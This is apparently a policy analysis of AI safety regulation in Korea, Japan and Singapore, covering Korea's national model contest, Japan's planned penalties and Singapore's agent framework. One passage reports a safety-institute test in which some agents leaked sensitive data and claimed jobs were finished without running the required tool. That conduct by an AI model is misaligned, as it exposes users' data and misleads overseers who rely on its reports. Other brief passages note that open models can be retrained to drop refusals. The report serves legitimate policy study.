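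As an emergency exception, the government will legislate quickly if the misuse of AI creates a real danger to people's lives, bodies or fundamental rights and existing law can't deal with it. As Kim describes it, however, the risk must already have materialised. The exception to the grace period is similar and has the same flaw for rare disasters. Fast legislation is a good response to a new kind of fraud because it protects the next victims, but a serious pathogen might not leave enough time to pass a law.

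The framework also allows separate laws where speed matters for industry, and gives AI data centres as the example. So the government will consider acting early to help an industry compete, but plans to act on misuse only once the danger has become real. Data centres are certain to need land and power, while nobody knows which AI disaster to legislate for, so the government can defend this difference. But Article 32 was also made in advance, and it requires developers to look for possible disasters even though the government didn't know which might occur.

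The Korean AI Basic Act excludes defence, so a separate law is planned for it. The requirements of that law are still undecided. It could put military systems under a duty similar to Article 32, with an independent body inside the security services to check the results, or it could mainly make it easier for the armed forces to buy AI.

At the same meeting the committee created seven task forces. One will prepare Korea for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI action plan. By March, another is to produce a method for diagnosing AI security and at least three scenarios for failures at AI data centres. A third will look for ways to collect more than a trillion tokens of training data, about a tenth of the amount assumed in the estimate for A.X K1.

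It is encouraging that a government in this position is planning for superintelligence at all. But a target of ten additions is easy to meet with proposals of any kind, including more computing and subsidies. In September, Seoul Shinmun reported that Bae preferred responsible development to slowing down, under a headline that Korea could not afford to lose speed. The task force could test what this means in practice by asking which safety-report results would lead MSIT to suspend a Korean model, and who would decide.

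## Whether safety counted in Korea's contest for a national AI model

During the grace period, MSIT can rarely order a company to fix or withdraw a model, but it can stop funding one. It has already dropped three developers from the Independent AI Foundation Model project, a contest in which teams receive chips and data, and the weakest lose that support about every six months. The contest shows very little sign that public money gives the ministry power over safety, although such power should be easiest to see there. Safety was worth a few points out of 100, had no pass mark, and probably didn't decide any of the three eliminations.

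### What the ministry had to offer

In August 2025 MSIT chose teams led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, which belongs to a games company. Kan and colleagues report that for the first round the government gave three of the teams computing power equal to about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It also spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts. It offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

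By the third round, the chips alone were worth about 40 billion won (nearly $30 million) per team for six months, according to Ahn Se-jun's report on the August 2026 results briefing. A start-up would presumably accept demanding safety tests to keep that much computing power, and even SK Telecom might prefer the tests to leaving the contest publicly.

MSIT mainly asked for capable models. They were supposed to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, as Nam (2026) explains in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The teams also had to make their work openly available.

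### Round one and the rule that removed Naver

MSIT announced the first results in January 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, outside experts' evaluations for 35 and users' evaluations for 25. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that LG scored highest, with 90.2, while the five teams averaged 79.7. NC AI scored lowest and was cut.

Safety was one of five areas in a National Information Society Agency (NIA) benchmark worth 10 of the 40 benchmark points, alongside mathematics, reasoning, long texts and reliability. If all five areas counted equally, safety was worth 2 points out of 100, so it could have changed NC AI's result only if the team above it had a very close score.

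Naver had enough points to continue, but MSIT disqualified it for lack of originality. Its model used encoders from the Chinese company Alibaba to turn images and sound into a form the language model could process. MSIT accepted borrowed designs but wanted every team to train its own components from scratch. Kan and colleagues say the ministry settled this rule only after the teams had submitted their models. Naver said it could replace the encoders at any time, but it didn't appeal.

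This episode is the contest's best evidence that MSIT can be strict. The ministry enforced a pass mark against one of Korea's best-known technology companies, under a rule it had left vague, after experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs. It could have enforced a safety pass mark in much the same way. The difference seems to be that using a Chinese encoder defeated the purpose of a sovereign AI programme, which an unsafe Korean model would not have done.

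### Round two, point by point

Motif Technologies won the vacant place in a supplementary competition, then lost it in August 2026. MSIT initially kept the detailed scores private, but released them after Motif asked and the other teams agreed. The table uses the figures in Kim (2026), *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*.

| Test (maximum points) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
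|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA benchmark, including safety (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Outside experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Heads of AI start-ups (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| General public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

The NIA benchmark now had eight areas, including "safety" and "social safety". If all eight areas counted equally, those two were worth 3.75 points together. The true figure may differ slightly. Upstage had a higher raw total than SK Telecom but slightly fewer points after conversion, which suggests that some areas counted for more than others.

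The rest of the scoring had little to do with safety. The Artificial Analysis index, from an independent testing company, combines nine tests in areas such as coding, banking tasks and scientific reasoning (Seo Hyo-bin's report on the index results). One checks whether a model makes up facts, but none checks whether it would help an attacker. The experts gave marks for strategy and technology, for achievements and plans, and for the wider effects of the work. They also applied a minimum standard, again for originality.

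Experts could still reward safety informally. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that LG got credit for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI. But SK Telecom's strengths included supplying its A.X K1 model for defence, a use that the Korean AI Basic Act exempts from safety duties.

Motif's safety score did not cause its elimination. Even full marks on the whole NIA benchmark would have raised its total only to 68.1, still behind LG. SK Telecom and Upstage would each have finished ahead of Motif even without any of the 3.75 safety points. LG could have been eliminated over safety only by failing nearly every safety question, and safety was one of its better areas.

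The user tests eliminated Motif. Without the 25 points for those tests, LG would have come last with 50.1 points, and Motif would have had 51.7. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung nevertheless said at the briefing that no single part was decisive. Kan and colleagues object that users knew which company had made each model, so they may have favoured famous companies, and that nobody outside the evaluation knows what tasks they tried. MSIT rejected Motif's appeal in September.

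Giving safety only a few points may have been reasonable at the time. Motif scored 47 on the outside index, compared with 62 for Anthropic's Fable 5, so the contest models were probably less dangerous than models already on sale. The lack of a minimum safety score matters more than the small weight. Under a points system, a team can make up for a dangerous model by building a pleasant website, and a larger weight for safety would only make this harder.

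The results also came too late to serve as a safety check. All four teams released their latest models openly in July, and MSIT announced the results on 18 August. A team that failed would have lost its chips, but its model would have stayed in circulation.

Another problem with ordinary safety benchmarks is that they usually check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and someone who downloads an open model can retrain it to stop refusing. For open models, it is more important to measure how much they could help an attacker once the refusals are gone, which requires specialists of the kind MSIT has.

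### The institute that could have run the tests

Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory under MSIT. The ministry therefore oversees the safety testers as well as the contest and the law. But the institute had no role in the contest's published scoring.

The institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, according to Lee Na-yeon's June 2026 report. But the list it published in May 2026 gave little more than the models' names and the kinds of test. The main exception was Kanana, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao, which the institute had tested with an industry standards association. The public could not tell how well most of the others had done.

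Lee reports that some in the industry think publishing the results would have been awkward because it would have exposed the gap between foreign models and Korean ones, including those in the contest. If they're right, the wish to promote Korean AI limited what Koreans could learn about its safety. But they are outsiders guessing at motives. A new institute that can't demand access to models might also keep results private so that companies keep bringing it their models.

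In June 2026 the institute began to change this policy by publishing detailed results from a joint test with Singapore's safety institute on whether AI agents leak data. The testers gave agents ordinary jobs that involved sensitive information, then checked how well the agents did the work and whether they opened, sent or revealed anything they shouldn't have. Agents that did the work well often still handled the data unsafely. Some also reported a job as finished when they hadn't run the tool it required.

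This test was sensible because it caught a failure that a question-and-answer exam would miss. But the report called the models A, B and C, so customers couldn't use it to avoid the bad ones. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to publish nearly everything in future. But Kim said a company could refuse and some names might be withheld on request, and the companies with the worst results have the most reason to object.

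MSIT could easily get around this, at least for Korean models, by giving chips only to contest teams that consent to publication. The teams already give their models away, so they can hardly argue that a test result would reveal valuable secrets.

By October the institute was testing for abilities related to cybersecurity, national security and autonomous behaviour (Jung Hyun-jung's report on a visit there). These abilities are much closer to the risks behind Article 32 than anything the contest scored. The institute had also signed an agreement with OpenAI to share methods for testing high-risk abilities, and MSIT had signed agreements with Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Anthropic agreement covers red-teaming of agents and the risk of Korean-language misuse.

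Nobody seems to have pressed MSIT to bring this work into the contest. In Seo Hyo-bin's survey (2026), academics and industry figures who suggested improvements for the third round mostly wanted more varied benchmarks and clearer tests of usability. One said a Korean model should meet the country's security needs, but none proposed a test for catastrophic misuse. The teams help MSIT set the criteria for each round, and they have no obvious reason to ask for another test they could fail.

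### Officials who used to work for the contestants

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, ran LG AI Research before he joined the government in 2025. Ha Jung-woo, who became standing vice chairman of the National AI Strategy Committee in August 2026, used to head Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center, as Nam (2026) notes in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*. Ha was the president's AI secretary before he ran unsuccessfully for parliament in 2026.

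Naver's exit is decent evidence against simple favouritism. MSIT disqualified the company in January 2026, while Ha, a former Naver executive, was advising the president, and it did so on a point where it could easily have defended leniency.

It is weaker evidence about LG, which benefited from having one fewer strong rival. LG had the lowest score on the outside index in round two and survived because of the user tests, the hardest part of the contest for outsiders to repeat. Someone looking for favouritism towards the minister's old company would examine those tests.

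The scores give little support to that suspicion. The 49 start-up heads preferred SK Telecom to LG, and the public scored the two almost equally. Bias towards famous names would explain Motif's low marks even if the minister had no influence. MSIT also picked the public panel at random from about 1,400 applicants, checked its members for conflicts of interest, and dropped the highest and lowest expert marks for each team. These precautions make it harder to rig a result, though blind testing would have been better and cost little.

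Higher-level decisions are harder to check than the scores. Bae told parliament on 6 October that he had personally proposed the larger frontier AI project that MSIT now plans (Seo Hyo-bin's report on that hearing). On 23 October he said the original idea was to give the work to the contest's two eventual winners. His former employer, LG, was one of the three teams left, so it would have had a good chance of a share. He said MSIT switched to an open call to avoid concentrating support on particular companies, according to Seo's account of the later hearing. That was the right change, but an opposition lawmaker who wanted to see how the project came about learned that some of the meetings had no minutes.

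A ministry can also treat every contestant fairly but be too invested in the contest's success. Dropping Naver caused MSIT some embarrassment, but three teams remained and it could recruit a fourth. MSIT would find it much harder to delay the only Korean model with a chance of reaching the frontier, regardless of where the minister used to work.

### The larger project that comes next

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and MSIT concluded that the contest was too small to keep up. Ryu said in Lee Na-yeon's October interview that companies and experts had told the ministry the competition was now on a different level. For a few weeks it was unclear whether the contest would continue, until MSIT confirmed that it would, alongside a separate frontier project.

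The original plan was to name the two winners at the end of 2026. The third round now runs until the end of January 2027, with a decision expected in mid-February, so as of early December LG, SK Telecom and Upstage all remain in the contest. Elimination may also matter less now. Bae wrote in a September post, reported by Seo Hyo-bin, that the government should think less about whom to drop and more about how to develop more candidates. Giving more chips to more teams is probably good for Korean AI, but it weakens the threat of elimination, which any safety condition would depend on.

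The frontier project is far bigger. MSIT plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), including 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Private investors are supposed to match this investment. On 2 December, parliament passed the 2027 budget, which allots 9.4 trillion won of MSIT's money to AI overall (Kim Dong-won, 2026). The ministry had planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed.

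Ryu thinks matching the richest American companies is unrealistic, but hopes to come close to the best Chinese open models (Ahn Se-jun's report on the October briefing). Even if the new chips were no faster than B200s, 10,000 of them could reach Article 32's computing threshold in a little over four months. It would then be hard to argue that Korean models are too weak to need a safety pass mark. Bae says the project is needed partly to respond to cybersecurity threats (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*), and a model that can do this could also help attackers.

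The government intends to buy a stake this time instead of giving a grant. As a shareholder it could insist on seeing test results and perhaps appoint directors, which would give it more say over a launch than it had in the contest. But a delay would reduce the value of its shares. Bae has told parliament that failure could seriously affect the whole economy, and a minister who believes that will find it hard to hold back a finished model. The state would do better to write its right to stop a release into the investment agreement, before it pays for the chips.

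In late October MSIT had still not decided who would carry out the project or how the investment would work. Because the money is an investment, the state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the project's finances. The AI Safety Institute could likewise review its safety by testing each model before release and reporting to someone outside MSIT.

Even that might not be enough if there is only one company to fund. Ryu says experts agreed that Korea should concentrate its resources. Park Chung Hee's officials usually let at least two firms into an industry, so when Shinjin failed they could give its car factories to Daewoo. The contest's winners could replace a failed company, as Daewoo did, only if they had enough computing, and about 1,000 chips each would leave them far behind a company with 10,000.

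## Japan: whether cooperation works without penalties

Korea's ministry can fine a developer that defies its orders, though only by a small amount. Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 provides for no fines or orders and relies on firms to cooperate. Less than fourteen months after the act took full effect, the government began designing penalties for providers of the most capable models, so it evidently doubts that cooperation is enough for those providers. There is little evidence from those months on whether cooperation works, because officials have publicly used their powers on fake sexual images, hiring software and copyright, but not on a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

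### What the act asks of firms

Most of the act addresses the government. In Japanese Law Translation's English text, the basic principles in Article 3 include keeping AI research in Japan, making the AI industry more competitive and taking a leading role in international cooperation. The government must write guidelines that follow international norms (Article 13) and a national plan (Article 18). The prime minister and every other minister form a headquarters that coordinates the work.

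Under Article 7, any business that develops, sells or uses AI should "endeavor" to create new industries with it and "must cooperate" with national and local measures. Firms have a stronger duty than universities and citizens, who only have to endeavor to cooperate. But the act doesn't define a refusal to cooperate or attach any consequence to one. On a literal reading, a firm that ignored a safety request would breach the same duty as one that ignored a campaign to collect better data.

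Article 16 is the closest thing to an enforcement power. It requires the government to analyse cases where the wrongful or inappropriate use or development of AI has harmed people's rights and interests. Officials can then give firms guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". They can also publish their findings, and have done so. But the article gives them no explicit power to enter an office, demand documents or stop a service.

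The act also responds to harm that has already happened. In October 2026 a Cabinet Office working group began to review it, and some members asked whether officials could request a report when they only feared a violation, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's report on the group's first draft. Others noted that sector laws mostly govern the use of AI, so no rules cover a model while its developer is still building and testing it. The lack of rules at that stage is a serious gap in protection against catastrophic misuse.

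In early 2024, Japan's government signalled a preference for strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A year later, the interim report of the government's AI study group (2025) recommended combining existing laws with guidelines instead. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) gives the usual reasoning, that this approach encourages firms to act voluntarily and avoids excessive rules that might hinder innovation.

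### The guidelines and the two plans

The headquarters adopted the Article 13 guidelines on 19 December 2025. The study group had wanted them to follow the Hiroshima Process, an international framework that Japan led. Ministries then write more detailed guidance consistent with the guidelines.

The AI Guidelines for Business are probably the most practical document for companies. They are voluntary and separate the tasks of developers, providers and users. The two ministries responsible for them plan an update for March 2027 that covers AI agents, according to an October 2026 report in Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Its measures include giving an agent as few permissions as possible and stopping it when it behaves abnormally. This is good advice, since an agent that can only read a calendar, for example, can't transfer money.

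The cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. Four days earlier, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had ordered an expanded version with investment targets for the following summer, according to a Cabinet Office discussion paper (2026). Officials gave the public less than a week to comment on the draft. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, protested in June 2026 and noted that the December guidelines had gone through a similar process. The short comment period is evidence against the idea that industry dictates Japan's AI policy, but it is also an odd way to treat people whose voluntary cooperation the policy needs.

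The second plan, of July 2026, is largely a response to AI agents. Japan's Cabinet Office worries that one malfunction could set off others and cause a large failure, that nobody will know who is responsible for an agent's decisions, and that agents will find and attack software flaws without human help. It promises rules for ministries that use agents, and technical standards for building control functions into models. The rules for ministries should be easier to put in place, because the government can bind itself without anyone else's cooperation.

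Japan is less ambitious than Korea about building everything at home. The Cabinet Office wants "open AI Sovereignty", which means using several models so that no single country or company can cut Japan off. It also means making Japanese chips, equipment and materials hard for others to do without. The ruling party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) had also proposed moving from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty". Korea disqualified Naver for using a Chinese company's encoders, but Japan's approach readily allows American models. The country's safety will therefore depend heavily on safeguards that foreign developers design.

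The plan combines legal, technical and management measures to make AI reliable, including ways to trace what a system did and to share information in a crisis. It also adds a fourth principle, on trial, learning and iteration, to the three that the OECD's policy database records for the first plan. The new principle encourages everyone to try things first without "being bound by infallibility". That is sensible for a town hall that wants a chatbot to answer questions about rubbish collection, but a developer can't learn how to prevent a pandemic by trial and error. The Cabinet Office seems to recognise the difference, because the plan also provides for a continuing review of the AI Promotion Act to deal with frontier AI.

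### The money beside the rules

METI has run the GENIAC programme since February 2024 to help Japanese developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build products. Tsuruoka (2025), a METI official, told a safety symposium that the programme helps them obtain computing power, find data and meet other developers. One reason for the programme is Japan's "digital deficit", the gap between what the country pays for foreign digital services and what it earns from its own. The deficit reached 6.7 trillion yen (about $42 billion) in 2024, and METI fears that relying entirely on foreign AI would widen it.

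*Japan's AI Promotion Law Is Now Official*, from Tech Jacks Solutions, reports 502.7 billion yen (about $3.2 billion) for AI development in fiscal 2026, most of it for robotics infrastructure and models that handle images and sound as well as text. The article gives the wrong date for the act, so this figure should be treated with some caution. Government spending on chips is far larger, and by 2025 METI had approved about 1.7 trillion yen for the chipmaker Rapidus alone.

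The second plan cites projections that add up to 101.6 trillion yen of public and private investment in industry-specific AI, AI robots and semiconductors by fiscal 2040. These are projections rather than budgeted spending, and much of the money would be private, but they give a sense of the scale of investment the government has in mind.

Japan's AI Safety Institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time. Assuming an annual cost of 20 million yen per person, they would cost 600 million yen a year, or roughly 0.1 percent of the reported AI budget.

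### What the AI Safety Institute can test

The Japanese institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which METI oversees. The institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) puts the British institute at about 200 staff, and the American institute and the EU's AI Office at about 60 each. The first Basic Plan called for roughly doubling the Japanese institute's staff immediately, which would match the American institute but still leave Japan far behind Britain. Hiring that many people may be hard because AI specialists are scarce and civil-service rules limit what the institute can pay them.

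The institute acknowledges other problems. It calls itself a "virtual organization", and its members work under different rules for handling information. It also says that coordinating with a dozen ministries and agencies and five research bodies makes a quick response difficult. This would be a serious weakness if a developer offered it a week to test a new model before launch.

So far it has mostly helped firms test their own products. It publishes one guide on what to evaluate and another on red-teaming, and revised both in March 2025. In September 2025 it released free software that turns the guides into test questions and datasets, because many firms lacked the expertise to do this themselves. It published a guide to handling AI incidents in January 2026.

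The institute has also taken part in joint tests with its counterparts abroad, including one on how to evaluate models in different languages. This is useful for Japan because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Japanese. In October 2025, the institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic.

These activities are still some way from checking whether a new model could help with a biological attack. The status report describes no test of a named frontier model before its release. The institute says it will "start building" an environment for third-party evaluation, which should later allow it to study the misuse of frontier AI. So after two years it was still preparing for the work that matters most for catastrophic risk. The second plan assigns it to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, but in November the working group was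 still discussing what role the institute should have under a revised law.

### Why guidance used to bind

Japanese officials have long relied on administrative guidance, in which a ministry asks a firm to do something the law doesn't require. Defenders of the AI Promotion Act can point out that firms usually complied. A well-known case from 1965 shows why. MITI asked steelmakers to cut production, and Sumitomo Metal refused. MITI then threatened to reduce the company's import quota for coking coal, which it needed to make steel, and Sumitomo gave in.

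Ministries have fewer such threats today. Import quotas of that kind are gone, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 forbids officials to treat a firm badly because it declined their guidance. An AI start-up that hopes for another round of subsidised computing might still follow the guidance in case officials don't strictly obey that rule. Writing safety conditions into the subsidy contract would be better than relying on an implied threat.

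Consultation gives domestic firms another reason to cooperate. At the first meeting of the government's AI expert panel in September 2025, seven of the sixteen members present came from companies, including Sakana AI, ABEJA, NEC and Sony, according to the official minutes. The institute's director also attended. Firms that help write a guideline will find it easier to follow, but they also have the chance to keep its requirements weak.

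Concern for their reputation may lead firms that don't need subsidies to cooperate. In August 2026 the government adopted a code on generative AI and intellectual property, under which a firm either follows each principle or explains why it doesn't. The code asks firms to publish an outline of their practices and answer questions from copyright holders and users. It carries no penalties, but the Cabinet Office will publish a list of firms that accept it. Watanabe (2026), a lawyer who briefs companies on the code, thinks ignoring it would hurt them, because customers and business partners will see who is on the list. He adds that a firm can't justify not following a principle just by saying it has no system in place, and must also give a date by which it will have one.

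Amber V (2026) reports in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* that the Japanese public is less impressed because the code isn't binding. It's too early to know who is right. The government could try the same method on safety by listing the developers that let the institute test their models before release. Ordinary users would probably never look at the list, but banks and hospitals might, and it would cost very little to publish.

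### How officials have used their powers

The government began its first studies under Article 16 before it set up the headquarters. The Cabinet Office's September 2025 summary covers sexual deepfake apps and AI systems used in hiring and staff appraisal. Two later cases involved specific companies.

| Date | Subject | What officials did | Effect reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Apps that make sexual deepfakes | Published findings | Ministries to consider countermeasures |
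| September 2025 | AI in hiring and appraisal | Published findings | Ministries to keep watching, and act if necessary |
| January 2026 | Grok, the chatbot on the social network X | Asked X for immediate improvements and sent written questions | Its developer xAI restricted some image editing, but X had not replied |
| February 2026 | Seedance 2.0, a video model from the Chinese company ByteDance | Announced an inquiry and planned to contact the company | None |

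News reports on the last two don't mention Article 16, but the safety institute lists deepfakes and copyright infringement as subjects of investigations under it, so both were probably Article 16 investigations.

The Grok case is the best test so far. People had used the chatbot to alter photographs of real people into sexual images. On 14 January xAI announced limits on editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, according to The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Two days later Kimi Onoda, then the minister for AI strategy, said that X had not responded to the Cabinet Office's request, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). She threatened to consider legal measures.

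The company did change its product, but it was probably responding mainly to pressure from elsewhere, since it left the Japanese government's letter unanswered. Several other countries had started investigating before Japan did, and some of them could impose large fines. Japan's request may have added a little pressure.

The inquiry into Seedance began after people used it to make videos of Japanese anime characters. Onoda said the government could not overlook the unauthorised use of copyrighted work and planned to speak to ByteDance, according to Coinlive. This was a modest step, but she could do little else under the act because it gave her no power to demand documents.

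None of these cases involved a named Japanese developer. That may mean that Japanese firms behave well, or that officials settle problems with them privately, as administrative guidance has often worked. Either way, the claim that guidance binds domestic AI firms hasn't been tested in public. According to the working group's minutes, one unnamed member said that voluntary information gathering under Article 16 works in some places and not in others.

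### Whether guidance can move foreign developers

The act applies to foreign companies that do AI business in Japan, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. Getting them to comply is harder, because OpenAI and Google don't need Japanese subsidies and mostly decide in California when to launch a model.

The Japanese government does have some influence as a customer. It is rolling out GENAI, an AI service, to 180,000 public employees, and could refuse to offer them any model that the safety institute hadn't tested. Because GENAI is designed to work with several models, officials could drop one supplier without shutting down the service. A firm that lost this contract might also find it harder to sell to Japanese banks.

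But the government also needs the developers. The second plan calls for using frontier AI to find weaknesses in important public systems before attackers do, and the best models for this come mostly from a few American companies. Japan's cyber defenders need access to those models, so the government has less leverage over the developers than the ministry had over Sumitomo, which needed its permission to import coal. Officials who depend on that access will be reluctant to confront the developers over safety.

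Foreign developers do cooperate when it requires little of them. Besides Anthropic's memorandum with the institute, Google and the Japanese offices of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to the working group on 11 November 2026. But attending a meeting is a much smaller concession than postponing a model, and there is no public sign that Japanese guidance has delayed a frontier release.

### The penalties now planned

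The working group's draft proposes binding rules only for highly capable models that pose one of a few specified risks, and leaves everything else to existing laws and guidelines. Providers of such models would have to take safety measures and report to the government. Officials could first recommend changes and then order them. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, an outline of 18 November lists cyberattacks and terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials among the risks, and limits penalties to firms that disobey an order or fail to report.

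The government presented an outline of the bill on 27 November and wants to submit it to parliament (Jiji Press, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, 2026). According to IT Home's summary of a Kyodo report, the bill would require companies to report serious accidents, and the government mentions loss of control as a reason for the change. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) lists proposed penalties of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses and up to a year in prison for individuals, and mentions on-site inspections.

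That fine is about thirty times Korea's maximum, but Google's parent company had roughly that much revenue every minute in 2024. The prison term might worry a manager in Tokyo more, though that manager may have no say over a launch in California. Inspections and orders could affect companies' behavior more than either penalty, especially if an order can suspend a service.

The bill doesn't prove that guidance failed, since no frontier developer is known to have rejected a Japanese safety request. Jiji links the change to a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, and officials seem to have wanted a way to respond before any developer refused. According to IT Home's earlier summary of Kyodo's reporting, the aim is to deal with malicious companies that won't talk to the government. Under the planned system, a cooperative developer would still mostly receive requests and recommendations, and the government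 would issue an order only if those didn't work.

Japan is also still promoting AI. In the same week, the government's regulatory reform council was discussing how to remove rules that slow the adoption of AI and self-driving cars, with recommendations due around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. The two efforts are compatible. Some members of that council had argued in a June 2026 opinion paper that modernising regulation includes adding rules where the risks justify them, and that stronger enforcement would help firms compete on equal terms.

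The group has yet to make the hardest choices, including how capable a model must be before the duties apply. Some members wanted to set that threshold by what models can do as well as by computing power, which would mean relying on an institute that is only starting to build its own tests. They also worried that Japanese firms would carry most of the burden if officials couldn't enforce the rules abroad, and that nobody could be held responsible for an openly released model whose developer is unknown.

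The group also had not decided whether the rules would cover research and development or only services offered to users. If they cover only services, a company could train a dangerous model in Japan and have no obligations under them until it offered the model to users. An attacker could then steal the model before Japanese officials had any right to see its test results.

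## Singapore: whether testing and standards can replace a general law

Singapore has no general AI law. Japan has one without penalties, although its government plans to introduce some. Singapore's government publishes guidance, builds testing tools and leaves enforcement to sector regulators, such as those for banking. This helps companies in Singapore use AI safely, but it does much less about frontier developers. Nearly all of them are based abroad, and Singapore wants them to open offices there.

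### Why there is no general law

*Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown for companies entering the market, calls the country's approach "pragmatic, sector-specific, and use-case centric". If a bank's AI system wrongly refuses loans, for example, a banking regulator already has powers over the bank and staff who understand loans.

The government also argues that the science of testing isn't ready. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok, the MP Cai Yinzhou asked whether Singapore would require content filters and watermarks. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information, or MDDI (2026), replied that testing standards were "still developing" and pointed to its practical guidance. This is a fair reason not to write a particular test into law, since the test could be obsolete within a year. But it also weakens the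 government's case for relying on testing instead of a law, because an immature test is no more accurate when companies use it voluntarily.

Ministers haven't ruled out legislation. In July the MP Alex Yeo asked what would trigger it, quoting a promise in the updated national AI strategy to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". MDDI (2026) listed factors that include how people deploy the technology, what harm might result and how well existing measures work, and it repeated them in a later reply. None of these is a threshold, so a developer can't tell when the government would act. The effectiveness of existing measures is especially hard to judge for catastrophes, because even a weak measure against a rare disaster looks effective until the disaster happens.

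By the autumn, ministers sounded less comfortable. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of MDDI, wrote in September that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). On 2 October she said AI companies' own safeguards were insufficient because malicious users can turn to openly available models (CNA, 2026, *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*). Four days later, CNA reported that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses.

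Teo's aviation comparison is a better argument for a law than for the present system. Teo says neither passengers nor crew would board a plane without safety assurances. They have reason to insist on those assurances because they would be on the plane if it crashed, whereas a dangerous AI model may harm people who never used it. Most aviation safety standards are also mandatory, and a regulator can ground a plane that doesn't meet them.

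| Tool | Who it is for | What can happen to a firm that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify and the testing starter kit | Companies checking their own AI products | Nothing |
| Framework for AI agents | Companies that deploy agents | Nothing directly |
| Monetary Authority's AI guidelines | All financial institutions | Closer supervision |
| Personal Data Protection Act | Organisations that handle personal data | A fine of up to S$1 million or 10 percent of turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher |

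The privacy fine could be far larger than any penalty in the Korean AI Basic Act. But it applies to the misuse of personal data, and a model could help with a biological attack without using any personal data.

### Advice for companies that use agents

IMDA, which both promotes and regulates AI in Singapore, published its guidance on agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026 and revised it in May after more than 60 companies commented. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, and it has four parts.

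The first is about limiting what an agent may do. IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", meaning the tools and systems it can use, from its autonomy, meaning how freely it can choose its steps. A company should give an agent only the access it needs for its task, and no permissions beyond those of the person it acts for. IMDA prefers technical limits to written instructions. If an agent shouldn't delete files, the company should block the delete function, because an attacker might get the agent to ignore an instruction.

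Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, applied this to its own IT help desk. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically check each step. An agent now handles the 60 percent of requests that Dayos considers low-risk, such as password resets, without involving an engineer beforehand. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which includes security changes.

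This method is sensible, but the scores depend on the company's judgment. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible. However, attackers often get into companies by persuading a help desk to reset someone's password, and the company cannot undo any data theft that follows. Dayos also sells the platform it was assessing, and an outside reviewer might have put those requests in a stricter category.

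The second part of the framework makes named people responsible. Senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams look for attacks, and users report problems. A person should approve irreversible actions such as payments. IMDA recognises that people who have approved hundreds of correct actions tend to stop reading. It therefore suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take, since someone who approves everything within two seconds is probably not checking it.

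The third part covers technical controls. Before launch, companies should test whether an agent completes its tasks, follows policy and uses its tools correctly. They should then introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it, since it may encounter situations that nobody tested. The fourth part covers telling users what the agent can do, what data it can see and what remains their own job. IMDA also wants staff to keep practising the skills that agents take over, which would help them notice mistakes and carry on working if the agent fails.

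IMDA can be blunt about specific products. It advises against running an unmodified version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on systems that handle sensitive data or money, and against installing it on a main work computer. A company that follows this advice will probably have fewer accidents.

The advice is less useful against catastrophic misuse. Most of the harms IMDA lists are ones a company could cause by mistake, such as leaking data or disrupting another firm's systems. Someone who wants an agent to attack a hospital network will not limit its permissions. Each organisation also decides for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable, even when most of it falls on other people.

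### Who does the testing and who pays

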